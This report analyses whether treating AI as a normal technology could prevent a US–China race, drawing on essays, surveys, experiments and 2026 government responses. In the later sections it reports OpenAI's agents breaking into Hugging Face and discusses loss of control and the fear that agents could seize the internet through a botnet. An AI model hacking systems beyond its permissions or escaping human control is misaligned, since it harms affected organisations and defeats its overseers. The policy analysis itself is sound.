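*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from May 2026, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Non-proliferation worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons, though at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The methods are widely known, and rival states can match the best models within months. The essay argues that if restrictions delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, governments should use that time to build defences that will still work once everyone has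 it, such as stronger cybersecurity for hospitals and power grids, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite software that finds security flaws as a precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools too, with better access to the systems they were protecting, and became safer overall. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was rough, and that at one time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

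Resilience fits well with a less competitive view of AI because, like RAND's proposal to withstand a rival's head start, it would make coming second less dangerous. But some resilience measures would be a mistake if AI turns out not to be a normal technology. Publishing models freely helps defenders and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, yet Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend that governments cautiously pursue such measures for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. They also hope for wider agreement on policies that help in either case, such as protecting whistleblowers and building expertise in government.

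### A race without a finish line

Narayanan and Kapoor regard arms races as an old problem with known solutions. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulators made them bear the cost of the harm. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo was careful and now leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell that business.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that even though no regulator stands above countries, they have "no straightforward reason" to compete by neglecting safety, because a country that deploys unsafe AI mostly hurts its own people. The paper compares AI with nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, because a reactor accident does most of its damage at home.

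That comparison holds only for the kind of AI Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. Their essay leaves out military AI, although people who talk of a race with China fear a Chinese military advantage most. And an AI that escaped its developer's control would not stay within one country's borders. They set this aside because they consider catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They also found no sign in 2025 that Washington or Beijing was neglecting safety to adopt AI faster, and noted that the rhetoric of a race was about developing models rather than adopting them.

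Alexander made the case against a finish line more vividly in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before he worked on AI 2027. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford did well from cars, and Toyota did too, much later. The car industry still matters to Mannheim and Detroit, but cars didn't change the balance of power between countries.

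Alexander thought AI would resemble stealth bombers rather than nuclear weapons in nearly every scenario, since a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals had slightly worse planes. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't, and when the United States built the atomic bomb, its rivals had nothing that could destroy half a city. Alexander made an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which a country six months behind might find that its rival had developed fusion power and starships overnight.

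He used this exception against people who dismiss the danger of AI and still want to win. If AI is just another technology, a safety delay does little harm, because a country that falls behind can buy or steal what it needs. If AI can suddenly improve itself beyond recognition, being first matters a great deal, but nobody would have time to check that the AI still did what its owner wanted. Everyone he knew who believed in such a takeoff expected it to end in disaster. Someone who says that AI is ordinary and that losing would be catastrophic is taking the low danger from the first view and the importance of winning from the second.

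The argument works well against the officials who wanted the United States to win the AI race so that it could set global standards. It doesn't show that they were wrong to compete. Leading in cars was good for Detroit for decades, and Alexander allows that better technology could decide a badly timed war. But since the loser can try again, no country has much reason to take a serious risk to come first.

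### Competing to spread the technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the view a historical basis in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the countries that gained most were those that spread a general-purpose technology widely through their economies. Many historians instead attribute the rise of great powers to their inventions or their hold on the most advanced industry of the day. Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies Ding's book as a source for Narayanan and Kapoor.

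Ding looks at three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists and inventors, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, repair and adapt iron machinery across many trades. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, the science-based industry of the time, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories and trained many ordinary engineers to use them. In the third, Japan took much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to American businesses using computers more widely and having more people who could program them.

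A government that accepts this history may conclude that the country that builds the first very capable AI could gain less than one that copies it a year later and trains a million people to use it well. A few historical cases can't prove a general rule, and Britain and the United States had other advantages, such as coal and a large home market. Also, none of the three technologies could improve itself. Still, the cases undermine the assumption that the country that invents a technology profits most from it.

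Ding's argument can easily become a reason for a different race, to spread AI first. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that AI has no threshold that gives anyone a decisive advantage and that Washington is wrong to copy the Manhattan Project. It then says the economic advantage comes from "being first to diffuse" AI, and that "in this race, China is likely outpacing us". Its evidence includes more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and China's 54% share of the world's new industrial robots. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standards, downloads are weak evidence of diffusion, because many people who download a model hardly use it. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it.

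A race to diffuse AI would still be safer than a race to build superintelligence. The United States and China can both win it, since American hospitals lose nothing when Chinese hospitals use AI well. Neither country has to hide its progress or fear a sudden defeat, and a product that fails in public sets its adopters back. The race is most dangerous in the armed forces. The Cipher Brief's article suggests that the advantage in war may go to whoever fields AI-enabled systems fastest, and criticizes the American military because it can take over a year to certify a model. An army that followed this advice might shorten the tests that keep its weapons under control.

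### If takeoff is fast after all

This framing removes the race by ruling out a fast takeoff, so it can't convey urgency about one. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they reject such scenarios and so see no need to plan for a world beyond the one they describe. In the guide, they say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. They add in a footnote that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, designing and building its own successors. By July 2026, Narayanan was describing the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity".

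A government that relied on the framing would therefore have little warning, and it would have to be fairly sure the framing was right before giving up a race. Suppose it thinks the winner's advantage (W) is 0.1 if AI is a normal technology and 1 if takeoff is fast. Suppose it also thinks losing control would be no worse than losing a winner-take-all race. With two equal states and the other assumptions of the earlier worked example, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that it would hold back alongside its rival only if it put the chance of a fast takeoff below about 32%.

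The result changes if the government also fears losing control of a superintelligence after a fast takeoff. If it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, mutual restraint is stable however likely it thinks a fast takeoff is. This agrees with Alexander's reasoning that control is likely to fail in the same world where winning matters. To have no reason to race whether takeoff is slow or fast, a government has to believe both the normal view and the shared-risk view.

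In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who wrote AI 2027. All five agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. They also agree that things would not be normal if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next ten years, but they disagree about whether that will happen. The three AI 2027 writers gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system would have to learn from long experience of the real world, which nobody can rush.

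All five would be alarmed if AI improved rapidly in secret, and want governments to watch for it. This warning takes the possibility of takeoff seriously without suggesting that whoever gets there first will win, and people can support it whether or not they expect a takeoff. It gives a government a reason to monitor its own companies, but is less useful to a government that suspects a foreign laboratory, since whistleblower protections and audits at home won't reveal what is happening there.

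### Fast in the laboratory, slow outside it

Some writers accept that AI may soon improve very quickly but doubt that the rest of the world will change as fast. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026, describes a future in which AI takes over AI research, capabilities grow dramatically, and most of the public and most politicians hardly notice at first. Commentators then complain that the promised revolution has not arrived. The essay describes AI in this scenario as a "normal exponentially self-improving technology" and treats the scenario as the pessimistic case for research automation before considering a more dramatic one.

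*Lossy self-improvement* questions the feedback loop itself. It accepts that language models are already good enough for much valuable office work, but doubts that they can simply keep accelerating their own progress. Narayanan's keynote combines both kinds of doubt. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

A hybrid view of this sort could be a useful message to governments. Officials could hear that AI might become far more capable within a year or two, which makes safeguards urgent, but that a rival with better AI would still need many years to turn it into factories, income and weapons. That delay would make a lead less valuable. A state that distrusted its rival could be more patient, because falling behind would not mean immediate defeat.

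Describing AI as a normal technology is most convincing when applied to the economy. Even a brilliant robot design needs a factory, and a factory needs permits, power and machine tools. The description is less convincing for software. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to go through an organisation's slow process of adopting AI. The same is true of a state's own hackers. A country whose AI could suddenly break into almost any network might threaten its rivals within weeks, while its hospitals were still working out how to use AI to transcribe doctors' notes.

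People who expect strong AGI also argue that it could spread through the economy faster than past technologies. Those spread slowly because people had to learn to use them and work out how to reorganise around them. AI that learned and adapted better than any human could do some of that itself. It still couldn't make a legislature change the law or a patient trust a machine, but a government that wanted military power badly enough might remove such obstacles, as governments do in wartime. So the hybrid view supports restraint only as long as a state's best AI still needs a great deal of human help outside the laboratory.

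### Evidence from 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Clark argues on his website that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. The paper reports preliminary evidence that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and copies of an AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions more.

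Much of the evidence comes from companies. Anthropic reported in August that its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* that the researchers think AI could, within two years, do most projects that now take months.

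Those figures are striking, though Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work they had led. Even a large share of the work may bring only a small gain in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 90% to make it ten times faster. So it is not surprising that Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If eight times the code has not doubled the pace, something other than writing code must be holding research back, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

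Cunningham and colleagues likewise judge that the feedback loops in AI research are "not currently strong enough" for an intelligence explosion. The September paper also calls the explosion uncertain. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the obstacles the paper mentions are limits on hardware, work that is hard to automate fully, and diminishing returns from research. The researchers think the feedback loop could overcome at least the last two.

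In August, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, citing two case studies from Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents received questions from unpublished research papers and did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and a newer model might do better, but they suggest that choosing what to try and recognising a good answer could be harder to automate than running the experiments.

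Outside the laboratories, the economy still looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In May 2026 they noted that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted their account of the labour market. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. National averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as young people looking for their first job. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still predicted that AI's effects would unfold over decades.

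Slow adoption is good evidence about how quickly today's AI spreads, but weak evidence against a fast takeoff. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a few companies while office workers elsewhere hardly used AI. Likewise, the guide says a breakthrough in capabilities shouldn't count against the normal view. Predictions about science may be more informative. The joint statement of November 2025 predicted that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. An Anthropic mathematician has since said he believes he has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, while working with Claude. The claim was unverified when Common Dreams reported it, and Claude was not working independently, but it already makes the prediction look less safe.

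The most useful figure to watch is probably the pace of research. If AI does a growing share of the work and progress still doesn't accelerate, the view of AI as a normal technology will have passed a hard test. If progress does accelerate, governments may have only months to respond. The September paper asks companies to report both AI's share of the work and the pace of progress, and to admit outside auditors. People who don't expect an intelligence explosion can support these requests too. But the paper also warns that a small lead could become a decisive advantage, and that even the prospect of such an advantage could cause an international conflict. Governments persuaded to watch for an intelligence explosion will probably hear this warning too.

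## What surveys and experiments show about public responses

In June 2018, researchers at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI tested how Americans respond to different descriptions of an AI race with China. The experiment predates ChatGPT by four years, but it is probably still the closest test of how such messages affect support for racing.

### The arms-race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report that all 2,000 respondents first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter read nothing more. The others each read one of three additional messages:

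- The pro-national message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the United States to invest much more in order to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo in which an American official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The danger message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they did not understand or could not control. It quoted Elon Musk.
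- The "common humanity" message gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Respondents then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The percentages below come from the study's appendix.

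| Message | Agree with military investment | Disagree with military investment | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Pro-national | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
| Danger (Musk) | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

Only the danger message had a statistically significant effect, and only on views of military investment. The share of people who agreed fell by about 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by 6. Zhang and Dafoe call the decrease slight in their summary, but they also write that the message decreased agreement by 27%. That figure may be a relative fall in the average answer. If "strongly agree" counts as 2 and "strongly disagree" as −2, the average among people with an opinion fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, or by 31%.

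The pro-national message did not increase support for military AI, but the experiment can't show what happens when people first hear that AI is a race. Everyone in it, including those who read no extra message, had just learned that an arms race was beginning and that both countries were spending billions on it. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could also reliably detect only shifts of about 9 percentage points or more in the share who agreed, so it may have missed smaller effects.

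The experiment also does not show that appeals to common humanity fail. The danger and common-humanity messages differed only in their quotations. Musk said national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Hawking said AI in general could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but that researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world". Respondents may have reacted to the speaker, to the mention of war, or to the lack of a hopeful ending. To separate these effects, researchers would have to attribute each quotation to each speaker.

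Support for investing in military AI was also almost unrelated to support for cooperating with China. The correlation was −0.05 overall and −0.12 among people who read the danger message; it would have been close to −1 if everyone had treated the two policies as strict alternatives. Many Americans apparently saw no conflict between them. Persuading people to support cooperation therefore doesn't necessarily persuade them to stop supporting a race, and Zhang and Dafoe conclude that communicators need to explain the trade-off.

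### Worry, regulation and a rival's lead

Pollsters ask about at least three different things: whether people worry about AI, whether they want rules for it, and whether they would let a rival take the lead. Someone can easily answer yes to the first two and no to the third, so worry about AI and support for rules don't show that Americans have turned against the race, though newer polls often give that impression.

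Most Americans worry about AI and support rules for it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

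Many Americans want both to slow or pause AI development and to compete with China. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to pause the development of powerful AI to allow time for safety assessments, and another 47% wanted to slow it down for the same reason. Yet 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China. If everyone answered both questions, at least 46% held both views.

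The share of Americans who say leading in AI matters depends heavily on the question asked. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) gives a much lower figure.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | It is important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries | 79% |
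| RAND | The importance of US leadership is at least 6 out of 10 | 72% |
| Quinnipiac, in El Balad | It is important to keep competing with China | 69% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Competing with China is extremely or very important | Slightly under half |
| Pew Research Center | US leadership is extremely or very important | 43% |

These results are more consistent than they look, because the two lowest figures count only people who gave the strongest answers. In RAND's survey, 37% gave the strongest answer, rating American leadership 10 out of 10. Most Americans seem to care about the lead at least somewhat, and perhaps two in five care a great deal.

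None of the questions in the table mentions a possible downside of keeping the lead. When pollsters do mention one, most people choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans supported such rules than opposed them, though support was weaker than among Democrats. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, a majority had also wanted to preserve the American lead and slow China down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar result from a Fox News poll, in which 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

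These two polls are better evidence about willingness to fall behind than the polls on worry, but the consequences they describe are mild. Change Research's respondents accepted that the United States might lose its lead, while Fox's could choose caution without being told that it would mean losing the lead. Neither poll described a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. People who would accept China having better chatbots might answer differently if asked about China being able to disarm the United States.

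Some evidence suggests that people change their answers about AI when they think about China first. In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project asked voters the same question twice. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted Americans to develop it as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. Half still preferred limits. The poll had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the argument and how much from being asked again after an obvious hint. Still, this shift towards racing was larger than any shift a message produced in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment.

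### Messages that might prompt action

Campaigners usually want people to act, for example by signing a petition, as well as to hold an opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed them four randomly chosen messages, and they picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act.

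Messages about jobs and children did best on average, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience, and underestimate exponential growth. Underestimating exponential growth would make a fast takeoff especially hard to explain. They note that they did not test these explanations.

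The method also measures only which messages people prefer to others, so a warning about extinction could lose to one about children's safety and still persuade many people who hear it alone. Because each theme has only three messages, a single message can change its average a lot. One strange line about AI as a therapist lowered the average for the mental-health theme, which otherwise scored about average. A message that makes someone sign a petition about jobs may not change that person's view of China. It could still help avoid a race, because a warning about lost jobs or harm to children does not imply a prize for whichever country builds superintelligence first.

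A real incident may persuade people of AI's risks better than a warning. In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious tested scripts on focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each line. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script, which cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

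The speakers and the evidence changed at the same time here too, so the conservatives may have objected to the executives more than to the idea. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script and does not report how many people took part. The finding is plausible but needs a randomized test.

The groups supported the proposed rules in July whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, which is another reason not to treat worry as a measure of support for regulation. The rules included stronger export controls on AI chips, so people could support the package while hoping to keep China behind.

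Some conservative men argued, as critics of unilateral restraint often do, that nothing would make China regulate itself if the United States did. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so in effect they saw AI as a trust dilemma. A message about American rules alone would not have addressed their concern.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script opposing the safety measures. Participants doubted its claims about rapid improvements in health, food production and the economy. This suggests that promises of vast abundance may have less effect than their supporters hope, since people who don't believe in the abundance have little reason to value a share of it. However, the script did not offer to share the benefits, so the test did not measure how people respond to such an offer.

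### Chinese respondents and elites

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, but a framing meant to prevent a race must also work in China. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

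Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation. The preferences for government control and for international rules were about a quarter as strong. China was among the countries with the strongest general support for regulating AI, but its respondents' preference for safety was small enough to be due to chance. Support for international rules was weakest in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement would matter most. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules.

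Lundgren and Tallberg did not test messages, and their proposals did not mention a rival that might get ahead, so a Chinese respondent who prefers national rules might still accept a treaty that also bound the United States. The study does show that people in China can support AI regulation without supporting international limits.

It also found that elite respondents, those with high incomes, a good education, and professional or managerial jobs, favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Few if any of them would have been officials deciding AI policy, but officials probably have more in common with this group than with the average respondent. Polls of the whole public may therefore overstate how cautious decision-makers would be.

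### Pilot experiments with crisis scenarios

A few very small experiments have used scenarios that resemble a fast takeoff. In one pilot, the 42 subjects came from a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers, so they were far more familiar with arguments about AI than the general public. About half first imagined being the American president. They read that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and that China would soon give it control of its military. Their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike, and 38% authorized it.

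All the participants then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years. Those who had read about the crisis rated each kind 5 to 9 percentage points more likely. For example, they gave a jointly monitored international AI project a 20% chance, compared with 13% in the other group. But these estimates don't show whether reading about the crisis made people more supportive of cooperation, since they might just expect a frightening crisis to force governments into it. The pilot also can't show whether the scenario made anyone more aggressive, because only those who read it faced the decision about a strike.

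Two later randomized pilots, with 39 and 40 Americans, measured attitudes to cooperation. One led people through a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligence, until most concluded that they would trust nobody. The other used a similar exercise about whether to strike China. Neither had a significant effect, but with about 20 people in each group, only a very large effect would probably have shown up.

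Support for cooperation also had little room to rise. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement that a joint international project was preferable to a race was already between 5.6 and 6.1. It is easy to agree with a statement like that when you don't have to give anything up. In the crisis scenario, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized the strike, even though the two groups held similar views on cooperation. If larger studies found the same pattern, general support for a joint project would be a poor guide to what people want once they think a rival is about to win.

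### The effect of a takeoff warning on support for racing

None of these surveys and experiments measured whether a message about fast takeoff makes people keener to race. Some measured only how alarmed people were. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026, before and after a talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The survey covered how likely people thought the danger was and how much priority it deserved. Someone could leave such a talk much more worried and conclude either that nobody should build superintelligence or that America should build it first.

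Time reported in 2024 that, in polling by the AI Policy Institute, 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanted American policy to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. These respondents seem to dislike the idea of a fast takeoff, but the results don't show what they would want if they thought China was about to start one.

In RAND's survey, people who were more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important, even after RAND accounted for their age, sex and education. They weren't noticeably more worried about Chinese leadership, so RAND suggests that they mainly saw an opportunity. This is a small reason for concern, because people who learn how powerful AI could become may also grow more interested in having it first. But the finding is only a correlation, and being familiar with ChatGPT or self-driving cars is different from believing in an intelligence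 explosion.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly giving people one of four texts, each describing fast or slow progress and stressing either the winner's dominance or the danger that everyone would lose control. All four would need the same speaker. Respondents would then say whether their country should speed up, whether it should hold back if its rival verifiably did the same, and whether it should hold back regardless. They could also rate how bad it would be to come second and to lose control, which would give rough estimates of W and C from the game model.

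Reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between any two of the texts would require about 1,600 people for each, or 6,400 altogether. That is less than half the size of Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. Recruiting enough officials in Washington and Beijing would be harder, and their answers could differ from the public's.

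## How governments responded to appeals to slow down in 2026

In 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing heard urgent real-world warnings about self-improving AI. In July, employees of the leading AI companies told the American government that the world had no way to control the pace of automated AI research. In September, the head of Anthropic made a similar case at greater length, and both governments reacted within days. Public statements can differ from private beliefs, but they show which parts of a message each government chose to repeat.

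### The employees' letter

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported the launch of the letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. It soon had more than 1,300 signatories. Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the former OpenAI researcher Ilya Sutskever, and Dario Amodei among them. The letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asks the United States to support an international effort to develop those tools.

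The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country could do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter makes more sense if they are in a trust dilemma, where each might slow down once it could see the others doing so.

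The letter makes its request without mentioning a rival or a prize. It also gave officials little to accept or refuse, and Fortune suggests that the careful wording may have reflected the regulatory climate. The US government had already held back American models that summer. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. The government was evidently willing to accept some commercial cost to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it could still want American companies to develop those capabilities first.

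### Two messages in one essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 12 September, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to control AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

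These passages present the danger as one the whole industry shares. Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
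3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

The essay describes a contest with China. In its most quoted sentence, which appears in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei writes that a key part of pacing is "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes another passage, in which Amodei warns that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

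| Question | Passages about shared risk | Passages about the lead |
|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | AI improves faster than anyone can learn to control it | China gets ahead and dominates democracies |
| How far should companies slow down? | Enough for safety work to keep up | By no more than their lead over China |
| What should governments do about China? | Share data on incidents and negotiate limits | Tighten chip controls and stop Chinese firms from copying American models |

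The two sets of passages are hard to reconcile in practice. Amodei thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but that democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead, which recent estimates put at about seven months. If those estimates are right, democracies acting alone would fall about five months short of even one extra year. To gain the full year, they would need a larger lead or a slowdown in China too. The essay recommends pursuing both, although efforts to hold China back make Chinese cooperation less likely.

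Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that it will obey the Chinese government. That criticism isn't entirely fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. In it, Amodei says that Chinese projects will run the risk of losing control, and that they could dominate democracies "even if they avoid those risks". He is less even-handed about American companies. He makes the familiar argument that the careful developer must win, describing these companies as carefully preventing the risks that Chinese projects will run.

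Bauschard has a better objection to the word "lead". One country can have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories or better cyber defences, and a lead in one area does not necessarily let either dominate. An official who hears only that the lead must be as large as possible cannot tell when it is large enough.

### The essay in the game model

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the essay with the model by Roussel and colleagues. It places Amodei in the Subversion scenario, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. In the model, greater fear of catastrophe stops the laggard from racing, but having fewer chips does not.

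The formulas support this reading, but they also partly support Amodei. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2, a laggard that races while the leader pauses has a 38% chance of winning, and it stops racing only if C, the cost of losing control, is at least 3.56. If chip controls doubled the lead to 0.4, the laggard's chance of winning would fall to about 8%, but it would stop only if C were at least about 4.09. A larger lead makes the laggard less likely to win, and so makes its racing less dangerous, but gives it no reason to stop. The model also leaves out the possibility of the laggard attacking, which a growing lead could make more tempting.

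The article also expresses doubt that anyone could enforce the limits. Amodei sets out four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which he considers unlikely. One level would limit how fast AI improves itself, and he cites the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a precedent. But satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

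The evaluators inside companies are supposed to solve this problem. They could probably tell the difference, but the article points out that they would depend on the company that invited them, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator. Chinese officials would have even less reason to trust evaluators an American company had chosen, unless China could send some of its own.

### What Washington took from the warnings

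President Trump repeated the essay's point about winning but rejected its warning about losing control. On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, he said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The next day he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy". He added that only China was happy about it and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

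The leaders of his party in Congress used the same reasoning against specific laws. When some Democrats wanted to delay a recess to pass AI safeguards, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that if Congress rushed, the United States "will lose the race to China". Senator Ted Cruz had said the week before that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". Cruz didn't deny the danger, but he assumed that the robots would remain under American control, which people who warn about loss of control doubt.

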